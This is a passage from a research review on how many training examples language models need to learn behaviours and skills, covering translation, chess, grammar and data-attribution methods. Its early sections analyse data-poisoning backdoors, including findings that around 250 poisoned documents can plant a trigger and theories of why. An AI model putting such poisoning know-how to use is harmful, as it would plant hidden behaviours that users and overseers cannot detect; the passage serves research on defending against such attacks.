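where *n*₀ is the minimum number of exposures for the behaviour, here between 100 and 250. Most backdoor experiments seem to fall in the range where *n*₀ is larger, and the biography experiments in the range where *f** × *D* is larger. If this account is right, 250 documents should stop being enough for the 600-million-parameter model once its corpus exceeds about 300 billion tokens. The longest run of Souly and colleagues at that size used 24 billion, so their data don't test this prediction.

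The share of training data that is corrupted also matters for a model's average performance. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much corrupted text harms a model's predictions of ordinary text when no trigger is present. The increase in perplexity approximately followed a power of the corrupted share. The same few hundred documents can therefore teach a specific behaviour while having almost no effect on the average loss.

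### Why so few documents may be enough

A backdoor takes up very little capacity. Identifying a trigger a few tokens long takes fewer than 100 bits, and choosing a behaviour that the model can already produce may add few more, while the 320,000 biographies contained about 15 million bits. Under the capacity theory, small size alone is not enough, but a backdoor may also lower the loss by more per bit, since one association improves the predictions for all the text that follows the trigger. Researchers could test this inference by teaching a model many thousands of unrelated backdoors and checking whether each then needs more documents. Clarke and colleagues taught one model five at once, far too few to strain its capacity.

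Surprising text could also change the parameters more. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is −(1 − *p*). The gradient's size is therefore close to 1 when the token was unexpected and close to 0 when the model was nearly certain of it. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. This explanation seems less important for the preference between companies, which came from ordinary-looking sentences.

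A related theory concerns how distinctive the trigger is. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron and calculates how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of the data contains it. If the neuron can only weigh fixed features of its input, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can also adapt a feature to the trigger, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). When the fraction falls 10,000-fold, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case and 10 times stronger in the second. Experiments with small image classifiers also found that learning features lowers the required strength. This helps explain why a small share of the data can be enough, but not why the number of documents needed should be constant, because the required strength still depends on the share.

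There is indirect evidence that backdoors reuse existing abilities. Pythia's training data already included some German, and the model could not have learned the language from a few altered examples. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, success with the more effective trigger averaged 30% after pretraining and 92% after fine-tuning on clean examples of computer tasks. The model had apparently learned the association from the altered documents and then learned how to act on it from the later data. A direct test would compare behaviours that a model can and cannot already produce, using the same number of documents for each.

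The idea that larger models learn more from each example has the most experimental support. Chang and colleagues' results for facts already suggested this. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same corpus, with 0.1% of it altered, and the average success rate rose with model size from 13% to 52% to 93%. Results varied widely between seeds, and the success rate also depends on how well each model retained the behaviour through later training.

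Forgetting makes this explanation more important. Altered documents were 48 million tokens apart for the smallest model and a billion apart for the largest, so the largest had more time to forget each one. If both models used batches of 4 million tokens and forgot at the rate Chang and colleagues measured for facts, the smallest would end training with about 77 times its gain from a single document, and the largest with about 9 times. If both still needed the same number of documents, the largest model must have gained about eight times as much from each one, forgotten more slowly, or both. Alternatively, backdoors may fade more slowly than facts.

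### How far a backdoor resembles a skill

A backdoor requires some generalization, because the model has to respond to the trigger in passages it has never seen. It must also learn when not to respond, and after fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B mostly ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger. In these respects, learning a backdoor is more like learning a rule than memorizing a passage.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that training on labelled examples can't make a model respond to exactly the inputs that satisfy a hidden rule if that rule is computationally too hard to learn from examples. A model that responded this way could tell which inputs satisfy the rule, so the training method would have learned the rule from the examples. In Kaneko's experiments, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters learned a rule that depended on one secret position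 in the input. They did no better than chance on a rule of the same form whose secret could be found only by solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The main experiment of Souly and colleagues uses a very easy rule, in which a fixed phrase always leads to the same kind of output. Calculating a slope also follows a single rule, but the answer depends on four numbers that change with every question. Repairing an unfamiliar clock requires a person to recognize its parts, work out what is wrong and choose a suitable method. Producing gibberish requires no such decisions, and no test case is harder than the training examples. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the behaviours as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The figure of 250 documents is therefore best read as the number needed to link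 one easily recognized cue to something the model can already do. The experiment did not measure how many documents a model would need to learn a skill with many steps, and the results for agents suggest that the number can be much larger.

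## How much of a skill comes from its own examples

A few hundred documents can be enough for a backdoor because the model has already learned most of the abilities it uses from the rest of the corpus. Almost any skill comes partly from the rest of the corpus. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 was an early sign of this. Its developers removed non-English web pages from the training text, but a language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, or 0.025%. Earlier research on training systems to translate without translated examples commonly used about 500 times as much French.

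GPT-2 could still translate a little. The developers showed it some English sentences with their French translations, then gave it a new sentence to continue with a translation. They scored the results with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. The developers attributed the higher score into English to GPT-2's strong grasp of English, which it had learned from the rest of the text.

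Ten megabytes is still more than a million words, so GPT-2 did not learn its French from a few documents. The case also doesn't show whether the model had seen any translations or only separate French and English text.

### Translation from stray bilingual text

Many corpora described as English also contain other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated that six such corpora each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. One of the six was OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training corpus. They read 200 of its lines that a classifier had marked as non-English and found a translation in two. GPT-2's training data therefore probably included some examples of translation, but not many.

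To find out how much such examples matter, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, studied the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They found over 30 million pairs of sentences that translate each other, covering English and 44 other languages. They then trained smaller versions of PaLM, removing more of the foreign text each time and replacing it so that the amount of training stayed the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt:

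| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but the smaller model lost more than half of its score without them. The larger model lost much less. Even after training on text filtered to keep only English, it could translate into English, but only from languages in the Latin alphabet, where many words resemble English ones. The filters made mistakes, so some foreign text must have remained. Translating out of English depended much more on foreign text, as it had with GPT-2.

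A model can also perform well in two languages and still translate badly between them. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other language. Removing the 2% of documents that mixed the two languages lowered the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that gave the same content in both languages, about 14% of those removed, raised the score to 20.2. Documents that switched languages without translating were five times as common, but restoring only those raised the score to just 12.4.

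So roughly 0.3% of the corpus accounted for most of what the models had lost. Without that 0.3%, they usually kept the gist of a sentence but missed details. One model translated "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" into German that meant "He's a hero to his family and his wife". Scores on answering questions across languages fell by only about 10%, and scores on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. The models had learned those tasks almost entirely from the separate texts in each language.

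The same sentences can serve as translation examples or not, depending on whether each one appears next to its translation. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) added Indonesian and Chinese sentences and their English translations to the training data of a mostly English model. With each sentence next to its translation, the model scored 27.5 from Indonesian into English and 22.0 from English into Indonesian. With the English sentences shuffled, it scored 14.7 and 2.0. They ran each version only once, but the differences are large.

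### Removing the targets and keeping the text

These experiments show that both the examples and the rest of the corpus contribute to a skill, but they don't measure the two contributions in a common unit. Removing a document also removes everything else the model would have learned from it. Marosi and Antal avoided this with target thinning. As with the ring-closing digits in molecules, they left the text in place and took a skill's targets out of the loss, but they often removed only some of them. When they kept a fraction *f* = 0.1, the model was trained to predict a tenth of the skill's targets and all the other targets.

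A program has to recognize the targets, so they mostly chose skills with exact rules:

| Training data | Targets they thinned |
|---|---|
| Chess games, one move per token | Replies to check, about 7% of moves |
| Othello, a board game | Passes by a player who has no legal move |
| Molecules written as strings | Digits that close a ring of atoms |
| Nested brackets of four kinds | Closing brackets |
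| Web text | Names of countries' capitals, verbs such as "is" and "are", and others |

Competence here means the model's performance on the skill. In chess, it is the probability the model gives to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gives to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack.

A model may have low competence at a skill because it saw too few examples or because it is weak in general. To separate the two, Marosi and Antal compared models with the same background loss, which is the prediction error on held-out text that does not involve the skill. They measured this loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A background loss of 2.8 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 6%, and 1.85 nats means about 16%.

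In chess models with 9.7 million parameters, keeping only 10% of the replies to check delayed the skill, so that the background loss had to fall by a further 0.40 nats before competence reached 0.70. Removing the same number of randomly chosen targets instead caused no delay. Keeping every reply but giving it 10% of its normal weight in the loss had almost the same effect as keeping 10% of them at full weight.

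Target thinning also gives a fair estimate of the effect of removing documents. When Marosi and Antal removed whole games that contained a check, leaving the same share of replies, the delay was 78% to 87% as long as with target thinning.

### The thinning relation

How much competence a model loses depends on how much the rest of the corpus makes up for the missing targets. Marosi and Antal derive this by treating a prediction as a weighted tally. When the king is in check, the model gives each move a probability proportional to how often that move followed similar training positions. Some of those positions were checks, but in the others players could make moves that would be illegal in check.

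Suppose the replies to check add 100 units of weight to the tally, and the rest of the games add 25. The replies to check are all legal, since the rules allow nothing else. Of the other 25 units, 15 happen to fall on moves that are legal here and 10 on moves that are not:

| Replies to check kept | Weight on legal moves | Weight on illegal moves | Odds of a legal move | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
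| All | 115 | 10 | 11.5 | 92% |
| 10% | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| None | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 60% |

Thinning takes weight only from the legal moves, so the odds fall in a straight line as *f* falls:

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) belongs to a model that trained on all the targets and odds(0) to one that trained on none of them. The corpus support, τ, is what the rest of the corpus adds to the right answer, measured in units of what the skill's own targets add. In the example it is 15 ÷ 100 = 0.15. The ratio odds(0)/odds(1) is then 15/115, or in general τ/(1 + τ). Dividing the equation by odds(1) gives

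odds(*f*) / odds(1) = *f* + (1 − *f*) × τ/(1 + τ) = (*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)

Thinning therefore changes the log odds by

ln[(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)]

In the chess models, τ was about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats and about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. The formula then gives these changes in log odds:

| Targets kept | Weaker model (τ = 0.15) | Stronger model (τ = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.6 | −0.7 |
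| 30% | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| 10% | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| 1% | −2.0 | −3.7 |
| None | −2.0 | −4.2 |

If the rest of the corpus contributed nothing to the skill, keeping only 10% of the targets would change the log odds by ln 0.1 = −2.3. The stronger model's log odds change by close to this amount. For the weaker model, keeping 1% of the targets is hardly better than keeping none, because the rest of the corpus contributes 15 times as much as that 1%.

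If clock repair followed the same relation, a τ of 0.15 would mean that the rest of the corpus helps as much as 75 more documents about repairing clocks, on top of the existing 500. With a τ of 0.015, it would help as much as seven or eight more.

### Why the deficit widens as models improve

τ can fall even as the rest of the corpus becomes more useful. Between 2.8 and 1.85 nats, the overall odds of a legal reply grew 1.5-fold in models that had never trained on replies to check, and fivefold in fully trained models. A better model learns more from the whole corpus, but it gains most from examples of the skill itself, so models trained without those examples improve but still fall further behind.

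Filtered models fall further behind when they keep fewer targets. Between 2.6 and 1.8 nats, the deficit grew by 0.22 on the log-odds scale for models that kept 30% of the targets, and by 1.39 for models that kept none. A filter that removes almost every example will therefore seem more effective in a stronger model. But that model may still be better at the skill than a weaker filtered one, and it needs less data to relearn the skill.

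To test the relation, Marosi and Antal calculated τ from fully trained and never-trained models, then predicted the results for thinned models without fitting anything to those models. The measured changes are smaller than those in the table because competence combines many positions, and where a model is already almost certain, a large change in log odds hardly changes the probability. After allowing for this, the relation predicted an average change of −1.03 for the smaller chess models that kept 10% of the targets, and the measured change was −1.07. Over all the thinned models of that size, the typical error was 0.04. Ignoring corpus support would have made it 0.92.

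The relation also worked for a very different skill. In 7-billion-parameter web-text models that had kept 30% of the targets for countries' capitals, the typical error was 0.14. Two runs of the same experiment differed by 0.31, so a much smaller error would have meant little. Ignoring corpus support raised the error to 0.61.

The relation did worse on six other skills. The typical error was between 0.26 and 0.80 for five of them, including closing rings in molecules and passing in Othello. For closing brackets, it was 1.7. The relation underestimated the harm from thinning for the three skills that never-trained models lacked completely. Marosi and Antal reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42 by fitting τ and a second number, the sensitivity, at each background loss. But a formula with two adjustable numbers at every point can fit many curves, so the closer fit is much weaker evidence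 for the theory.

Even in chess, the derivation seems only roughly right. It applies to single positions, so giving each position its own τ should improve the predictions, but doing so raised the error for the smaller models from 0.04 to 0.20. The weighted tally may describe the model's average behavior over many positions better than its behavior in any one of them.

### What a model does without any examples

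Under target thinning, the replies to check remain in the model's input, so it might still learn about them indirectly. For a stricter test, Marosi and Antal trained chess models with 9.7 to 163 million parameters only on games without a check, which make up about 9% of all games. They then tested each model at the first check in games it had not been trained on.

The results were similar. In positions with more than one legal reply, the legal reply these models ranked first matched the human player's move 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Picking a legal reply at random would match 29% of the time, and always picking the legal move that is most common in general would match about 40% of the time.

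But the models trained without checks put only 45% to 52% of their probability on legal moves, compared with 85% to 91% for fully trained models.

The models trained without checks had still learned something about the restriction. Marosi and Antal looked for pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where a different move was legal in each. A model that doesn't use the board position must rank the same move higher both times, so it can't get both right. The models trained without checks ranked the legal move higher in both positions for 65% of the pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest. Fully trained models did so for 93% to 97%.

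Some of this knowledge probably comes from related situations. Even when players are not in check, the rules forbid them from making a move that exposes their king to attack. Marosi and Antal removed the targets in positions where such a move was possible, and their estimate of corpus support fell by 63%. Removing 29% of positions at random lowered it by only 33%.

A skill's own examples may teach only part of it. A player can answer most checks by moving the king, capturing the attacking piece or blocking with another piece, but a check from a knight can't be blocked. When Marosi and Antal trained the smallest model on 3,072 replies to knight checks, its probability of a legal reply to other knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, as it did after training on 3,072 ordinary moves. Training on 3,072 blocks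 instead raised it to 89%. For this model, replying to check is therefore at least two skills, and a count of all the examples together would hide a shortage of one kind.

### Rare grammar

Language models can also learn grammatical patterns that their training data does not contain. In English, "a" normally can't come before a plural, but "a beautiful five days" is correct. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase of this kind from a corpus. Models trained on the rest still learned the pattern, because the corpus contained related patterns. This doesn't always happen. The paper also cites a study in which models learned from direct examples but failed to generalize from indirect ones.

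*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) extends the question to 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, the researchers set aside the direct examples and estimated which of the remaining sentences did most to help the model prefer correct grammar. When they removed the top 60,000 and retrained the model, accuracy on all 15 phenomena fell more than it did after removing a comparable random group. Indirect examples therefore contribute to each phenomenon, but 60,000 sentences is too large a group to show how many the model needs.

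For some constructions, the rest of the corpus helps little or even favors the wrong form. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a slightly different incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. In one set of pairs, a word such as "himself" comes before the name it refers to, as in "It's himself that Robert admired". Llama 3 70B, a Meta model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on this set.

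Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a 124-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text, and it scored 37.2%. When they replaced 1% of the text with documents that another model had written to include the construction, the score rose to 78.9%, far above that of the 70-billion-parameter model. These million tokens contained about 3,000 sentences with the construction. When the replacement documents did not target the construction, the score was 44.7%.

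Even 0.01% of the text, with about 30 such sentences, raised the score to 72.3%. But training went through the corpus 20 times, so 30 sentences gave about 600 exposures and 3,000 sentences gave about 60,000. The additional exposures added less than seven points, so most of the learning took at most 600 exposures.

The 30 sentences also made up a far larger share of this corpus than they would of a commercial one. In 15 trillion tokens, the same share would be about 4.5 million sentences. The experiment therefore can't show whether Llama 3's training data had too few examples in total or too low a proportion of them.

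Other constructions needed more examples. Renduchintala and Bhatia tried the nine on which the small model had done worst, and the 1% replacement improved eight of them by 12 to 48 points. Two of the eight still scored below 50%, and for two the smaller replacements gave erratic results. The ninth, another pattern involving words such as "himself", fell from 49% to 46%. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that another noun between such a word and the one it refers to misleads the model, and that overcoming this might take many more examples.

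### Prerequisite skills

If part of a skill comes from elsewhere in the corpus, training on the right related material should reduce the number of examples the skill itself needs. *Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines one skill as a prerequisite for another if training on an equal mixture of both teaches the second with no more total data than training on the second alone.

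One experiment used puzzles that state a chain of facts, for instance that *b* is the opposite of *a* and *c* is the same as *b*, and then ask for the value of one letter. A model that trained on questions about the first three letters in the chain learned to answer questions about the third in 36% fewer steps than a model that trained only on the third. Only one in three of its examples was about the third letter, so it needed about 21% as many of those examples as the other model did.

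Some useful combinations are less obvious. In three-digit addition, a model learned to give the last digit of the answer in 32% fewer training steps when half of its examples asked for the middle digit instead. It therefore needed about a third as many examples of the last digit, even though working out the last digit doesn't require knowing the middle one.

The effect also appears in ordinary language tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a model to write questions in Spanish, using equal parts of Spanish question writing, English question writing, and question answering in each language. After the same number of steps, its loss on Spanish question writing was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on that task, though it had seen only a quarter as many examples of it.

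Such gains depend on how the data is divided. When Chen and colleagues sorted a collection of legal text by source, only 4% of the possible links between sources showed a benefit. When they sorted a set of general instructions by type, 97% of the links did, so choosing particular types was hardly better than choosing at random. Neither division helps a developer much in deciding which data to train on.

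A prerequisite can be in a different language from the skill. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, written entirely in symbols. They discarded what it had learned about the symbols, kept the other parameters and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The model reached an average of 80% on 17 simple tasks, such as changing word forms and reading comprehension, with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than a model without the logic training.

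At the end of training, it scored 87.4% and the ordinary model scored 77.3%. The ordinary model's score must have fallen after reaching 80%, so the saving of 36 billion tokens is less certain than the gap in final scores. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80%, which excludes tasks that stayed too hard for all the models.

The kind of early training made a large difference. Models that started with nested brackets finished at 80.3%, while those that started with exercises in sorting and combining sets finished at 76.8%, slightly below the ordinary model. All of these models finished with perplexities on web text within about 1% of each other, so the background loss would not have shown which had learned the tasks best.

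## Tracing a skill back to the documents that taught it

Data attribution starts with a model's output, such as a correct translation, and estimates how much each training document contributed to it. Removal experiments instead start with a type of document, such as translations, and measure what a model loses when trained without it. An accurate attribution method would let researchers find the documents behind a skill without first guessing what they look like.

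### What would change without a document

The ideal measure of a document's contribution is how much the output would change if the document had been absent from training. Measuring this exactly takes a separate training run for every document, which means 365 million runs for C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages. *Under the Influence* adds that the result is very sensitive to randomness in training, so the effect of one document could be hard to distinguish from chance differences between runs. Some methods train many models on random parts of the data and work out each document's contribution from the differences between the models, but this also takes too much computation for pretraining.

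Influence functions, an idea from 1970s statistics, use a single trained model to estimate how its outputs would change if a document were added to or removed from its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

Let *J*(θ) be the average loss over *N* documents for a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(*z*, θ) be the loss on document *z*. Suppose that training finds the parameters that minimize *J*. If *z* gets a little extra weight ε, training minimizes *J*(θ) + εℓ(*z*, θ) instead. At the new minimum, the gradient is zero:

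∇*J*(θ) + ε∇ℓ(*z*, θ) = 0

The position of the minimum depends on ε. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

*H* × dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(*z*, θ) = 0

where *H* is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. The parameters therefore move at the rate

dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

Let *Q*(θ) be the log probability of the answer under study. Each document starts with a weight of 1/*N*, so deleting *z* means setting ε to −1/*N*. This changes *Q* by about

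(1/*N*) ∇*Q* · *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

The gradient of the document's loss, ∇ℓ, shows how strongly the document pushes each parameter. The inverse curvature, *H*⁻¹, converts that push into a movement. If moving a parameter would raise the loss on many other documents, its curvature is high and the same push moves it less. The gradient ∇*Q* then converts the movement into a change in the answer.

For example, suppose an answer depends equally on two parameters with curvatures of 100 and 1. One document has a gradient of 10 on the first parameter, and another has a gradient of 1 on the second. Each document moves its parameter in proportion to the gradient divided by the curvature, which is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 for the first document and 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for the second. The second document therefore has ten times as much influence, although its gradient is a tenth as large.

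Language models don't meet the assumptions behind this formula. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the parameters can give equally good predictions. As a result, some curvatures are zero or negative, and the inverse of *H* may not exist. Grosse and colleagues therefore use an approximation to *H* that has no negative curvatures and add a small positive number to each curvature. With these changes, the formula estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model slightly to fit the document better or worse, with a penalty for changing its parameters and its other predictions. This can differ from the effect of leaving the document out of training from the start, especially if the document helped a new ability to form.

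### Making the calculation affordable

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 10⁸ parameters and a curvature matrix with 10¹⁶ entries, but the two small matrices together have only 2 × 10⁸. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature in each direction separately. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers and held the attention heads fixed.

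The remaining work is computing a gradient for every training document, which for a full corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues instead searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, and reused each gradient for dozens of questions.

TRAK, a method from 2023, compresses the gradients by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. The dot product of two short lists is close to that of the original gradients, and the curvature matrix for the short lists is small enough to invert. Researchers can store the lists and reuse them for every new question.

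Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* to search all of C4, the corpus on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the reduced gradients for the whole corpus still take up 87 terabytes.

Searching so much text also exposed a weakness in the original method. Each method was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a passage stating the fact always ranks first. TRAK scored 0.401 when choosing from about 300 sentences per question, but 0.001 when choosing from 19.6 million. One reason is that some passages have large gradients whatever the question is, so they rank highly for every question. To prevent this, TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length. In a simpler version of the method, this change raised the score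 on C4 from 0.003 to 0.252.

### Searching for matching text

A text search takes much less compute because it doesn't use the model. To find exact matches, a program can sort every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then find a phrase among 10¹² positions in about 40 steps, because each step halves the remaining range. This is a good way to find the source of a recited passage, but it misses paraphrases and translations.

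BM25, a standard search formula, scores documents by the words they share with a query rather than by exact phrases, and gives rare words more weight. If *n* of *C* documents contain a word, its weight is about ln(*C*/*n*). In C4, a surname that appears in 100 documents gets a weight of about 15, while a word that appears in half of them gets 0.7. BM25 can find a document that states a fact, but it can't show whether the model learned the fact from it.

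### Influence spreads over many documents

Grosse and colleagues found no ordinary answer that depended mainly on one document. A sequence's influence is how much adding another copy of it to the training data would raise the log probability of the whole answer. For eight questions, influences above 0.1, which make an answer about 11% more likely, were rare, and none exceeded 1. The answers carried much more information than any one sequence contributed, so the model must have learned them from many sequences together.

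Influence was still far from even. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. These figures are rough because they leave out sequences with negative influence, which may cancel much of the positive influence.

For famous quotations, by contrast, the most influential sequences all contained the quotation itself. Even so, the top sequence for the opening of *Anna Karenina* had an influence of only 0.009, probably because the model had seen the line so often that another copy would have added almost nothing.

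The text that most influenced larger models was closer to the question in meaning but less similar in wording. For a question about how many hair clips someone had sold over two months, a highly ranked sequence for the model with 810 million parameters was a legal text about the clips on an elevator cable, while one for the model with 52 billion was a worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group. English sequences also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the same question as models grew. This makes it harder to list in advance the documents that teach a skill, since a large model may learn from pages that don't look relevant.

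Word order still mattered. A sequence had much influence only if the words related to the question came before those related to the answer, which fits the finding that models learn facts in one direction.

A document's influence is the sum of its tokens' contributions, which vary widely. Sometimes a single phrase accounts for most of the total. This finding led Rathi and Radford (2026) to filter tokens instead of whole documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A token's contribution also depends on the text around it, so it isn't the same as the effect of deleting that token. Grosse and colleagues also found that when only a few tokens had nearly all the influence, the sequence often seemed irrelevant. They don't know whether this is an error in the method.

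### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare facts with skills. For two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved short arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

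They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. These documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, probably because the larger model's questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. But for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained the result of a step and did not rank in the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

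The documents that most influenced reasoning showed how to do the calculation. The 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and the pattern mostly disappeared.

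Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, per unit of information in the answer. But influence was not spread more evenly across documents for reasoning. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, though this may be noise.

In a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, Ruis and colleagues found 20 different documents that showed how to calculate a slope. If the full corpus had a trillion tokens, it would contain about 8,000 such documents at the same rate, as well as others that didn't reach the top 100. Deleting the 20 would therefore probably make little difference. Even deleting all 8,000 would leave pages on algebra, graphs and programming that may teach parts of the method.

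The facts in this study may not have been rare either. The smaller model's top 500 lists contained 30 documents with an answer, spread over 22 questions. At the same rate, a trillion tokens would contain more than 500 such documents per fact. But we can at least tell which documents state a fact, and an obscure fact may appear in only a handful. It isn't clear which documents teach a skill, and there may be no small set whose removal would erase it.

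The models might also have learned to reason from a few very influential documents that weren't in the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the documents they found were clearly relevant and the arithmetic was simple. They also left out the data used for fine-tuning, which may have taught the models some of these methods.

### Stating a fact and influencing its recall

Even for facts, the documents that state the answer are often not the most influential. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 on 5,415 factual questions. They checked whether each method's top ten passages for a question stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

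| | TrackStar | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a passage in the top ten that states the fact | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Average rise in the probability of the right answer | 2.11 points | 0.83 points |

Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had over twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90 points.

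The second measure favours TrackStar because the effect of one training step is close to what a gradient method calculates. It also measures what the finished model would learn from a passage, which may differ from what the model learned from that passage during pretraining. Still, the result shows that text can make an answer more likely without stating it.

Some of these passages support a guess. When the model was asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, and the model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the name. Other passages supply one step of an inference, such as one that says a writer was born in Amsterdam when the question asks for his native language. As models grew and trained for longer, passages that state the fact ranked higher, so better models seem to rely on them more.

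### Checks against retraining

Researchers still dispute whether influence scores agree with retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the adjusted version of the question, not against models trained without the documents. Ruis and colleagues did retrain, but only for fine-tuning. Removing the most influential examples lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number chosen at random or by gradient similarity. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in the approximations, fine-tuning that may stop short of a minimum, and changes in parameters that don't always change behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites more recent work in which the scores only weakly predicted the effects of removing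 or reweighting data.

*Under the Influence* contains a more direct test for pretraining. The researchers trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They deleted every sentence they could find that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept the test cases that only the model trained on the full text got right, which suggests that the deleted sentences had taught it the answer. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each case came from the deleted set.

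The results depended on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the deleted set. For words such as "himself", the figure was 30%, while BM25 found the right sentences every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. These scores are far above chance, since the methods were choosing from about 5 million sentences. But a developer who deleted the top ten sentences for a fact would mostly delete the wrong ones. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris without France.

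The retraining also shows that facts are hard to remove. The first Wikipedia model correctly identified about 660 of the 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. The second model still got about 400 of these right, although the researchers had deleted every sentence they found with both names. The search probably missed some sentences, and the second model may have guessed or inferred other answers. The test was multiple choice, which makes guessing easier, but a fact counted only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings.

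### Groups of documents and the time of training

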